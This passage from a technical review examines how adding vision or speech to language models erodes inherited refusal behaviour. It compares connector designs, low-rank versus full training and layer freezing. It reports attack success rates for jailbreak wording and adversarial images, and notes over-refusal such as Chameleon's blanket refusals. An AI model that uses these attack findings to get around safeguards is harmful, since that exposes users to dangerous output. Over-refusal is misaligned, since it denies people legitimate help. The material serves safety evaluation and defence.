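Image tokens with high scores lower the probability of every text token, including those in a refusal. Peng and colleagues noticed that Tar occasionally produced image tokens in text-only tasks, though they do not consider this the main cause of its harmful answers. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem in the released Apertus 1.5 models, which write only text, by deleting the image rows from the output layer. This removes the image tokens from the softmax denominator and leaves the text tokens' scores unchanged.

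When a unified model generates an image, it may have no way to refuse in words. Seven of the open models have a published refusal rate of zero on requests for harmful images, which Peng and colleagues attribute to separate generation pipelines that leave little room for refusal. This explanation may be right, but the zeros don't prove it, because the judge was instructed to label images only "safe" or "unsafe" and to mark a refusal as safe.

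### Janus-Pro and Emu3 had no aligned backbone

Several of the lowest scores in Uni-SafeBench don't measure inherited alignment, because the models were built on backbones that had no alignment training. Janus-Pro's listed backbone is DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, and JanusFlow's is a smaller base model from the same family.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless compare Janus-Pro, which was safe on 63.5% of the harmful text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, at 97.8%, and treat the gap as a sign that unification makes a model less safe. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat is an ordinary vision-language model that had been through safety training. The version without that training, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, has the same backbone as Janus-Pro and is the fairer comparison. It was safe on 64.8% of the requests, and its difference from Janus-Pro could easily be due to chance. So the 34-point gap probably reflects the chat model's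 later training, and these results give no evidence that learning to generate images made Janus-Pro less safe.

The benchmark lists Emu3's backbone as "Llama-8B". This can only refer to the architecture, because Emu3's developers trained it from scratch and it inherited no weights from an aligned Llama. Emu3 responded safely to 17.3% of the harmful text requests. It also scored 33.9% on MM-Safety, a test of harmful requests with images, which was the lowest score in the Apertus team's comparison. Both results show how unsafe a model can be if it never learned to refuse, so they aren't evidence that discrete tokens destroy refusal.

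### Chameleon's near-perfect score

Chameleon's refusals all come from its own safety training. It has the highest score in Uni-SafeBench, with 99.3% of its answers judged safe across the five tasks it could perform.

Most of that score comes from refusing almost everything that includes an image. One task extends SIUO, in which the picture and the text are dangerous only in combination. Chameleon refused 93.0% of these requests, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 0.6% and still responded safely to 92.4%. Chameleon is unlikely to have spotted the hidden danger in nearly every case, since it answered only 24.5% of the questions correctly on MMBench, a test of ordinary image understanding, compared with 84.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

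Peng and colleagues call this indiscriminate refusal, and Rando and colleagues also found that Chameleon often refuses harmless instructions. The MMBench score alone can't show how much is due to over-refusal and how much to poor vision, and Uni-SafeBench doesn't include harmless requests that merely look dangerous. On the text-only MMLU, Chameleon scored 50.8%, slightly above Show-o2, so its usefulness seems to collapse mainly when there is a picture.

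Its refusals were also vulnerable to adversarial images. Rando and colleagues found that images optimised to provoke harmful answers raised the attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model from 2.5% to over 70%, so converting images to discrete tokens did not prevent these attacks.

Circuit breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, did carry over to images despite being trained only on text. Images optimised against the protected model succeeded on at most 10% of requests. This suggests that the model processes harmful requests with and without an image partly through the same internal mechanisms. However, the protected model often produced gibberish, which also prevents harmful answers. Rando and colleagues also didn't apply the defence to a model with a projection adapter, so the result can't be credited to the shared vocabulary.

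### What developers of recent native models disclose

Most recent models that developers call natively multimodal represent images as continuous vectors rather than discrete tokens. According to An and colleagues, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 pass images through a vision encoder and feed the resulting vectors into the language model. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also mixes continuous image vectors with text. Xu and colleagues note that the 12-billion-parameter version has no separate vision encoder and projects raw patches directly into the embedding space. Models such as Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next, which handle images as both input and output, still use discrete tokens.

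Much less is known about the leading commercial models. An and colleagues compared only open models and models whose technical reports make the architecture clear, and included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Rando and colleagues described GPT-4o and Gemini as early-fusion models based on their developers' reports. Uni-SafeBench lists no backbone for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, which responded safely to 94.6% and 87.2% of the requests they were given. Without a backbone to test, an outsider can't tell whether those safe answers come from text alignment, training on harmful images or filters around the model.

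Apertus 1.5 is one of the few models whose developers describe both the design and the safety training in detail. About 16,000 of its 3.7 million supervised fine-tuning examples, or 0.4%, are refusals. Xu and colleagues say that safety behaviour comes mostly from the later alignment stages, especially one that trains the model to follow a published charter of principles. The model has already learned to read image tokens before these stages, which appear to use only text. If they do, its refusals on image requests depend heavily on what it learned from text.

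On MM-Safety, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 responded safely in 62.0% of cases, or 65.8% when it reasoned before answering. Apertus uses discrete tokens and had mostly text-based safety training, and it scored between two models that use projection adapters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (57.6%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (78.0%). The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 71.5%, although its training did not include the charter stage. Either its larger size made up for the missing stage, or charter training contributes less to safety with images than the developers' description suggests.

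Xu and colleagues don't report results for text versions of the MM-Safety requests, so the scores don't show how much the images reduce refusals. An outside evaluator could measure this, because the developers released a checkpoint after each main stage of training. Running matched text and image requests on the 8-billion-parameter model before and after the preference and charter stages would show whether refusals learned from text carry over to image tokens, and at which stage.

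## Choosing which weights to train

After choosing a connector, a developer can train only the connector, add small low-rank updates to the backbone, or retrain all of the backbone's weights. Vision training seldom rewards declining a harmful request, so changing the backbone's weights may make the model less likely to refuse such requests. Researchers call this forgetting.

| What training changes | Refusal on text-only requests | Visual ability |
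|---|---|---|
| Connector only | Unchanged | Often lower |
| Connector and low-rank updates that are off without an image | Unchanged | Close to full training, according to one developer |
| Connector and low-rank updates merged into the backbone | Can fall, sometimes further than with full training | Usually better than with the connector alone |
| Connector and all backbone weights | Can fall sharply | Usually high |

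Developers can also train the vision encoder under any of these options. Text-only requests never pass through it, so this can't cause text-side loss.

### Training only the connector

A frozen backbone gives the same text-only answers as before, provided the software and prompts also stay the same, but vision is usually weaker. Laurençon and colleagues found that low-rank updates raised the visual score of the input-sequence design by about nine points compared with freezing the backbone. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model that turns text, images and other inputs into vectors for search, also reports that freezing a text-only backbone seems to limit how well it understands other kinds of input.

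Unfreezing doesn't always help, though. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) compared a frozen backbone with low-rank updates in search models of two sizes. At 0.9 billion parameters, the updates improved results on every kind of media but lowered them on text. At 2.3 billion, they lowered results on everything, including by 10.5 points on speech and 8.4 on other audio. Neither study measures refusal, because search models don't write answers, but both are relevant to how much ability a developer gives up by freezing.

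### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The scaling factor α is fixed. At rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W.

If BA stays separate from W, the software can leave it out when a request has no image. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal uses this approach, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). Microsoft trained the connector alone, then the connector and vision encoder together, before adding low-rank weights to every linear layer of the frozen language model. These weights total 370 million parameters, almost a tenth of the backbone's 3.8 billion. Microsoft reports visual scores comparable to those of fully fine-tuned models and better than those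 of cross-attention designs.

This arrangement can still cause image-side loss. When an image is present, the low-rank weights process the words of the request as well as the image vectors, so even a plainly harmful typed request passes through weights that were absent during the backbone's alignment training. Phi-4-Multimodal's instruction data included safety examples, which may have partly offset this.

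Other developers merge BA into W permanently, so text-only requests also pass through the changed weights. Zong and colleagues compared this with full training, using the same connector and data. They also repeated both after removing harmful examples from the data. The table shows the percentage of harmful typed requests that each model did not refuse.

| Backbone and test | Backbone alone | All weights | Low-rank | All weights, cleaned data | Low-rank, cleaned data |
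|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, XSTest | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

On the original data, low-rank training reduced refusals more than full training did in all four comparisons. Without the harmful examples, neither method was consistently better. Zong and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones, under low-rank training. Their classifier flagged only 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, about 0.04%, although it probably missed some.

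The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. On XSTest, 4.5 points is nine questions out of 200. Developers also tend to use a higher learning rate for low-rank training than for full training, which could by itself increase forgetting. The 7-billion-parameter low-rank model also scored slightly lower on general language ability, at 46.8 against 49.0 for full training, so its extra losses weren't limited to refusal.

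The results do show that changing fewer parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its refusals. A small update can be enough to remove them because refusal may depend on only a few directions in the model's activations. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed refusal from several text-only models with rank-16 updates. After short training of the attention layers in four models, taking out the two largest directions of the update brought refusal back, so most of the damage must have been in those two directions.

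*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that safety after fine-tuning varied widely across models, datasets, ranks, choices of which layers to update, and evaluation methods. A comparison on two Vicuna models therefore isn't enough to show whether low-rank or full training is safer in general.

### Retraining all of LLaMA-2 Chat

The most detailed study of full training is by Lee, Kim and colleagues, who added vision to LLaMA-2 Chat. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which took about six hours on four H100 GPUs. They tested the model every 400 steps and found that the attack success rate on text-only requests rose as training progressed.

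The published rise in attack success rate from 10.4% to 54.4% averages two benchmarks with very different results. On SorryBench, where most harmful requests are direct, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, where the wording often disguises the harmful intent, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. The published averages imply that WildJailbreak has almost nine tenths of the weight, so the 44-point rise mostly reflects disguised requests.

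The model also refused fewer of XSTest's safe questions (19.6%, down from 68.0%), which made it more useful and suggests that training lowered its general readiness to refuse. That may not explain the whole loss of safety. When Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals of safe questions barely changed (27.3% to 25.3%). A general shift towards answering should have reduced refusals of both harmful and safe requests.

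However, the Vicuna result is hard to rely on. Its scores exactly match those the same paper reports for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the two may be the same model. If they are, its training data were not filtered for harm. Zong and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 8.8% of the safe XSTest questions, far fewer than 25.3%.

### Why the 96.2% on images is a separate result

With images, the retrained LLaMA-2 model had an average attack success rate of 96.2%, compared with 54.4% on text. The two figures come from different requests, so the 42-point difference does not isolate the effect of images. The image tests were MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and FigStep, and Lee, Kim and colleagues did not report results for typed versions of the same requests.

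The sets may also differ in difficulty. LLaVA-1.5 failed many of the MM-SafetyBench questions even when they were given as typed text. If LLaMA-2 Chat had already failed those questions before vision training, the training would not have caused the failures.

The score is also close to its maximum, which makes it hard to see differences between training methods.

### Three other models and their backbones

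*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. The three vision-language models connect vision to language in different ways. Each model received 40 questions on prohibited subjects, both in plain form and with four kinds of wording designed to get around refusals. The researchers classified all 1,800 answers themselves as refusals, neutral answers, harmful answers or unusable text.

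All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with the adversarial wording and 6 points higher with plain questions, a difference of only two or three answers out of 40. As in the LLaMA-2 experiment, the clearest loss of alignment was on requests worded to avoid refusal.

The comparison doesn't isolate text-side loss, because the researchers used a white image instead of removing the image. Later work found that blank images can shift the refusal threshold. In this study, the blank image led to more harmful answers than a relevant photograph when the wording was adversarial. The increase over the backbones therefore combines the effects of changed weights and of having an image in the input.

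### Whether the images are to blame

Further training on text can also weaken refusal, so learning from images may not have caused the losses in refusal seen after vision training. Separating the two effects would require training the same backbone on the same questions with and without images.

A study of audio models comes close to this. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned existing models on harmless questions, either as speech or as text transcripts, and measured their attack success rate on AdvBench. Audio Flamingo 3's rate was 7.7% before fine-tuning, 20.2% after training on a quarter of the speech data, and 2.1% after training on the corresponding text instead. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on text (16.4%) than on speech (9.4%).

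The paper attributes the difference to how each model connects audio to language. Audio Flamingo 3's projection adapter puts audio vectors far from the text that triggers refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps the two closer together. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. The results do show that neither form of data is always more damaging, and the connector's design may affect how much refusal a model loses in training.

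### Layers 6 to 14

Lee, Kim and colleagues also looked for the part of the network where the loss occurred. Earlier work on text-only models had identified layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2 Chat as "safety layers", which help the model recognise malicious requests. To see whether vision training had changed these layers, the researchers gave harmful questions to the original and retrained models and compared their activations at each layer:

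similarity = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h and h′ are the two models' vectors at the last position of the input. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It was already fairly low in layers 6 to 14 early in training.

This doesn't show that changes to those layers caused the loss of refusal. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a change to the weights in layer 3 can alter the activations at layer 10. The similarity also fell further in the deepest layers, which are not among the supposed safety layers. The comparison used only harmful questions, and harmless ones might have produced the same pattern.

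Freezing different layers during vision training provides better evidence about the cause.

| Frozen layers | Visual ability | Refusal of safe questions (%) | Attack success rate, text (%) | Attack success rate, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 25.1 | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 21.3 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only option that reduced harmful answers, and it didn't lower visual ability. The number of frozen layers can't explain this, because freezing the 17 layers from 15 to 31 didn't help. Even with layers 6 to 14 frozen, the attack success rate on text was still about four times that of the original LLaMA-2 Chat, and the rate on images fell only slightly. In the Vicuna experiment, freezing the same layers lowered the text rate by less, from 58.7% to 47.6%.

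The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The model with no frozen layers scored 58.6% in this test and 54.4% in the main results, although the paper describes the same recipe for both. Freezing the layers therefore prevented roughly 30% to 36% of the rise in harmful answers, depending on which score is the baseline.

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the same layers much more harshly, by training Llama-2-7b-chat directly on harmful answers. The original model refused at least 99% of harmful requests. After training, it refused 1% to 13% across three runs with no layers frozen, 0% to 10% with the safety layers (6 to 14) frozen, and 5% to 14% with the same number of other layers frozen. Freezing the safety layers preserved refusals no better than freezing other layers.

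The two studies are compatible. Training on harmful answers directly teaches a model not to refuse, and the unfrozen weights can learn this even when the others are fixed. Vision training doesn't target refusal, so freezing layers 6 to 14 may prevent some accidental damage even if refusal isn't located there. In another test by Lee, Lee and colleagues, freezing the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B kept refusal at 74% to 92% when 5% of the training data was harmful, but at only 8% to 14% when 15% was harmful. Partial freezing is therefore most promising for a developer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples.

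Developers can also choose weights by their function. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained different parts of existing vision-language models on new visual tasks and found that training only the language model's self-attention projections taught the tasks well with little forgetting. The study measured forgetting of visual skills, so whether training only these weights also preserves refusal remains to be tested.

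### Mixing in text

A developer who retrains the backbone can mix text-only examples into the vision data. These examples help preserve only the abilities and behavior they demonstrate. General text can preserve knowledge and fluency, but preserving refusal probably requires examples that pair harmful requests with refusals.

The LLaVA-1.5 data already include about 40,000 text-only conversations that users had with ChatGPT, according to *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), which tested many choices in the LLaVA recipe. Many of these conversations contain unsafe requests that ChatGPT declined. When the researchers removed the conversations, visual scores hardly changed, but a model built on the unaligned Llama-2 produced openly racist answers. They tested for such answers only informally, and found that the conversations mattered most for backbones without alignment training.

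Zong and colleagues found that the same collection of conversations also contains harmful material, including attempts to get around refusals. Cleaning the data can remove examples of refusal along with harmful answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues checked both questions and answers and removed any example that their classifier judged unsafe. If the classifier flagged harmful questions that were answered with a refusal, the cleaning also removed some of the model's only practice in refusing. Their experiment shows that a model can refuse less often even without training on harmful answers, but part of the drop might have come from having too few refusals in the data. A safer filter would remove harmful answers and keep refusals to harmful questions.

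Experiments on general ability support mixing text-only data into visual training. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) added text-only instructions to visual training data for Basque, at 17% of the total, and the model lost less of its backbone's Basque text ability. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Their average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same regardless of the amount of multimodal data. Neither study tested refusal, and LLaMA-2 Chat kept its general ability while losing refusals, so good scores on general benchmarks can't show that alignment survived.

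The backbone can also generate the text examples itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that training on self-generated text alongside new data reduced forgetting, especially with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. For vision training, such a penalty could take this form:

loss = vision loss + λ · KL(p_new ‖ p_backbone)

The KL term measures how far the new model's predictions on the text examples have moved from the backbone's. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and λ sets its weight. If the examples include harmful requests that the backbone refuses, the penalty favours keeping those refusals. It would also preserve any over-refusals and harmful answers the backbone gives on the examples.

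### Learning rate and repeated training

A lower learning rate makes each training step smaller, which usually reduces forgetting. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by applying low-rank updates to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both reads and generates images. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

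A single training run did no clear damage to the abilities it didn't train. But when the model was trained first on Welsh text and then on anime-style images, its perplexity on general English text rose from 12.2 after the Welsh training to 229.8 after the image training. At a fifth of the learning rate, the damage was about a seventh as large. Adding a KL penalty on text during the image training prevented the damage to general text ability.

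This is an extreme case, because the image-generation training gave the model no feedback on its text predictions. Ordinary vision training gives some, since the model answers in text. But developers often add vision in several stages, and the results suggest that a stage that is harmless by itself can do damage after earlier ones. Developers should therefore include refusal in their tests after every stage that changes the backbone. A drop may not be permanent. In the same experiment, later training on medical text brought general text perplexity back to 12.1, although the model did not recover its ability in Welsh.

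### Aligning before or after adding vision

Most developers start from an aligned chat model. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) describes the usual procedure as tuning both the connector and the language model with hardly any safety data, especially in academic projects. One reason, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, is that harmful examples with images are much harder to collect than harmful text. The finished model then depends on refusal behavior inherited from the chat model, which vision training may have weakened.

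The alternative is to add vision to a base model and do the alignment training afterwards. Vision training then can't erase refusals, because the model hasn't yet been trained to refuse. This order may not reduce visual ability either. *Prismatic VLMs* compared the base model Llama-2 with the chat model Vicuna as backbones and found no significant difference in visual scores, though the Vicuna version was wordier and more likely to describe things that weren't in the image.

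Alignment training done after vision training can work well on text. In tests by Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-VL-7B was far safer with later chat and safety training than without it. Pantazopoulos and colleagues recommend including safety training in the final stage, if not in every stage. However, the developer can't rely on inherited alignment and has to supply all the alignment training, preferably with images as well as text.

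Safety training during the addition of vision doesn't necessarily make a model as safe with images as with text. Microsoft included safety examples when it trained Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, and the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) gives a failure rate of 1.4% in its text safety evaluation and 4.5% in its image safety evaluation. The report doesn't say whether the two evaluations used matched requests, so the difference may partly reflect harder requests in the image evaluation.

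None of these studies tests the order of training by itself. A fair comparison would start with one base model, train it on the same alignment and vision data in both orders, and then measure refusal on matched requests with and without images. It could also include the swap of language-model weights that Meta used for Llama 3.2 Vision.

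## Comparing the designs on the same test

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, ran the same tests on a projection adapter (LLaVA-1.5-7B), a query transformer (InstructBLIP-7B) and gated cross-attention (IDEFICS-9B). They trained each model to refuse harmful requests in either text or images, then checked whether it also refused them in the other. The study is therefore mostly about refusals the researchers trained in, but it also reports how the three models behaved before this training, which is closer to the question of inherited alignment.

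### The three models before the new training

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from the unmodified models, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 4.

| Requests | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, from PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.7 | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| Typed, 72 written for the study | 36.1 | 15.3 | 31.9 |
| Written inside an image, from FigStep | 33.8 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
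| With images, from JailbreakV | 51.1 | 26.9 | 28.5 |

The designs rank differently depending on the test. LLaVA-1.5 gave the fewest harmful answers on PKU-SafeRLHF and the most on every other test. IDEFICS scored as almost perfectly safe on FigStep, but 92.6% of its answers there contained no refusal phrase, so it probably couldn't read the instructions in the images or didn't follow them.

The researchers tested the base version of IDEFICS, whose LLaMA backbone had no refusal behavior for it to inherit. None of the model's answers to the 72 typed requests contained a refusal phrase.

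The InstructBLIP results are harder to explain. Its developers kept Vicuna frozen, so it should refuse typed requests as often as Vicuna does. Yet only 11% of its answers on PKU-SafeRLHF contained a refusal phrase, compared with 42% for LLaVA-1.5, whose training changed Vicuna's weights. The two models may use different versions of Vicuna, or InstructBLIP may have received the requests without the chat format in which Vicuna learned to refuse.

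### Refusal trained in one form and tested in the other

The method is a form of unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content. Balaji and colleagues applied low-rank updates to the language model for 1,000 steps, minimising

loss = −0.5 · CE(harmful answer) + CE(refusal) + KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives an answer high probability. The first term makes the harmful answer less probable, and the second makes a fixed refusal more probable. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless examples close to what they were before training.

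For the text version, they trained on 1,500 typed requests and tested on FigStep. For the image version, they trained on 1,500 JailbreakV requests and tested on the 72 typed requests, which cover 12 harmful subjects from the training images, each worded six ways. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after training and, in brackets, the percentage that lacked a refusal phrase.

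| Trained on | Tested on | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.0 (2.0) | 1.1 (7.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Text | Images | 0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (4.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Images | Images | 2.4 (0.3) | 1.2 (0.7) | 7.9 (0.0) |
| Images | Text | 13.9 (40.3) | 2.8 (3.1) | 9.7 (31.9) |

Inherited alignment has to carry over from text to images, and all three designs gave almost no harmful answers when tested in that direction. They differed clearly only in the other direction, from images to text, which matters to a developer who teaches refusal with image examples alone. Even there, LLaVA-1.5 gave only ten harmful answers out of 72, IDEFICS seven and InstructBLIP two.

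The near-zero scores on images may also overstate how well refusal carried over, because a model that had started refusing every image with writing in it would have scored the same. After text training, the researchers checked general ability with TruthfulQA, a set of typed factual questions, but did not test harmless images. The models had scored only 3% to 11% on TruthfulQA before that training.

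Balaji and colleagues then tested the text-trained models on a more varied set of harmful requests written inside images, including some framed as coursework or fiction, in other languages, or in encoded text. Between 58% and 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, which the paper describes as recovering that share of the suppressed behaviour. Llama Guard 4 classified far fewer of the answers as harmful: 16.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 19.2% for InstructBLIP and 39.4% for IDEFICS. The paper gives rates only for the trained models, so readers can't tell from them how much of the suppressed behaviour returned.

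Putting the words in a picture can't fully explain why these requests succeeded, because the same models had refused nearly all of the FigStep images, which also contain written instructions. The disguised wording probably mattered, and it might have worked just as well typed, but the researchers did not test that.

### Results for each trained component

In another experiment, the researchers repeated the image training on one component at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers to the typed requests that were harmful.

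| Component trained | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 15.3 | 31.9 |
| Vision encoder | 36.1 | 16.7 | 31.9 |
| Connector | 36.1 | 27.8 | 31.9 |
| Language model | 16.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Connector and language model | 11.1 | 31.9 | 18.1 |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that the language model is the critical place to intervene. For typed requests, this follows from the designs, because a request without an image bypasses the vision encoder and the connector. The identical figures for LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS confirm this.

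InstructBLIP's rate should also have stayed the same when only the connector changed, but it rose from 15.3% to 27.8%, possibly because the software sent a placeholder image with every typed request. The placeholder would also have made the typed test more like the image training, which could explain why InstructBLIP's new refusals carried over so well. The clearest difference between designs in the study may therefore come from how the researchers ran the test.

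The runs that trained only the language model repeat the earlier image-to-text experiment with the same set-up. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP gave similar results both times, but the share of IDEFICS answers without a refusal phrase was 31.9% in one run and 4.2% in the other. IDEFICS resembles LLaVA-1.5 in one run and InstructBLIP in the other, so a single run per design isn't enough to compare them.

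The paper also contradicts itself about InstructBLIP. According to the text, training the connector and language model together gave the same result as training the language model alone, but the published figures are 31.9% and 2.8%.

The results on image requests are more useful to a developer who wants to keep the backbone frozen. Training only the connector cut IDEFICS's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakV from 28.5% to 6.5%. The same training cut LLaVA-1.5's rate only from 51.1% to 36.3%, and InstructBLIP's rose from 26.9% to 38.0%. IDEFICS's cross-attention layers are much larger than a projection adapter and may have more room to learn refusals. If the IDEFICS result holds for other models, a developer could use cross-attention layers to teach refusal on images without changing any text-only answers. However, IDEFICS also became slightly worse at ordinary questions about images.

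### Is the connector responsible?

Balaji and colleagues attribute the weak image-to-text transfer in LLaVA-1.5 to its connector. They argue that a projection adapter lets the language model develop separate pathways for images and text, while a query transformer or cross-attention links the two. They believe no change to the language model can overcome this.

Their own remedy gives a reason to doubt that. When they restricted training to the half of the language model's adapted blocks with the most influence on the other form of input, LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers to typed requests fell from 13.9% to 1.4% with the same connector. However, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, and some of these answers just repeated the question or "I don't know" many times. Part of the improvement may therefore come from damage to the model.

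The judge, Llama Guard 4, is another source of doubt. Three human annotators checked a sample of answers, and the judge had missed 74% of the trained models' answers that they considered unsafe. The harmful-answer rates measured after training are therefore probably too low, and the error may differ between designs.

The three models also differ in vision encoder, size and backbone, so even a perfectly run test couldn't show that the connector alone caused a difference between them.

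### Comparisons across model families

Other studies that tested several designs have the same problem. The table lists their main results with those of Balaji and colleagues. Only results from the same test are based on the same requests and judge.

| Test and measure | Model | Design | Backbone | Weights trained to add vision | Known later safety training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
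| FigStep, harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Projection adapter | Vicuna-7B | Connector and language model | None | 33.8% |
| FigStep, harmful answers | InstructBLIP-7B | Query transformer | Vicuna-7B | Connector | None | 12.4% |
| FigStep, harmful answers | IDEFICS-9B | Cross-attention | LLaMA, not aligned | Added layers | None | 0.3% |
| HADES, harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Projection adapter | Vicuna-7B | Connector and low-rank updates | None | 65.2% |
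| HADES, harmful answers | MiniGPT-4 | Query transformer | Vicuna | Connector, in the original recipe | None | 54.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, fall in refusal with an image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Projection adapter | Qwen2.5 | Connector and language model | Unclear | 32 points |
| MM-SafetyBench, fall in refusal with an image | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | Llama 3.1 8B | Vision encoder and added layers | Yes | 27 points |
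| Uni-SafeBench, fall in safe answers to text | Tar-7B | Discrete tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All language-model weights | None | 32 points |
| Uni-SafeBench, fall in safe answers to text | Bagel | Continuous vectors | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Language model included | None | 47 points |
| Uni-SafeBench, fall in safe answers to text | Show-o2 | Continuous vectors | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Language model included | None | 9 points |

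The table can't rank the designs, because any two models with different designs in the same test also differ in backbone, training data, which weights were trained, or later safety training.

Models with the same design can also differ widely. The ten recent models that Li and colleagues tested all process image and text positions in one sequence. When a harmful picture came with a neutral request, Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time, while its thinking variant, which reasons before answering, refused 50.8% of the time. That 43-point gap is larger than most of the differences between designs in the table.

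Models that Li and colleagues class as native did no better on this test than adapted ones. The average refusal rate was 61% for native models and 68% for adapted ones.

The models' internal activity also differs. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) compared Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision, which all place projected image vectors in the input sequence. Activations linked to refusal differed clearly between answered and declined questions in Qwen3-VL but overlapped heavily in Phi-3-Vision.

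### Studies that hold the backbone or data fixed

Better-controlled comparisons exist, but they measure visual ability. Laurençon and colleagues used one language model and one vision encoder, with both frozen and adapted weights. Their setup is almost right for testing refusal, but they compared only two designs and did not test how the models handled harmful requests.

*ViCA* (2026) comes close in another way, by retraining LLaVA-1.5 at three sizes so that text positions read the image vectors through cross-attention while the layers leave those vectors unchanged. The retrained models kept between 97% and 100% of the original's average visual score, so a difference in refusal from the original would be fairly easy to interpret. They don't have Flamingo's added layers and gates, though, so any such result might not apply to Llama 3.2 Vision.

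The choice of vision encoder can also affect which design performs better. In *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy* (2026), Zhou and Xie trained small classifiers to decide whether a caption matched an image. Joining the image and text vectors end to end beat cross-attention by 4 to 5 points when both came from CLIP, which had already learned to place matching images and captions close together. They report that cross-attention did better when the encoders had been trained separately.

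Their explanation is that cross-attention helps when the image and text vectors are not yet aligned. But when they added noise to the CLIP vectors to weaken the alignment, the advantage of joining them grew from 1.3 to 2.8 points before disappearing. If the explanation were right, the advantage should have shrunk from the start. The classifiers contained no language model, so the study provides little evidence about refusal, but its results are still a good reason to repeat any comparison of designs with a second encoder.

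### Evidence from speech models

Developers add speech to language models much as they add vision, using either continuous vectors or discrete audio tokens. With speech, too, the loss of refusal varies more between models than between designs. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the same 246 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech. The average attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but the models differed widely.

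| Model | Audio input | Text (%) | Speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous vectors | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous vectors | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous vectors | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous vectors | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 |
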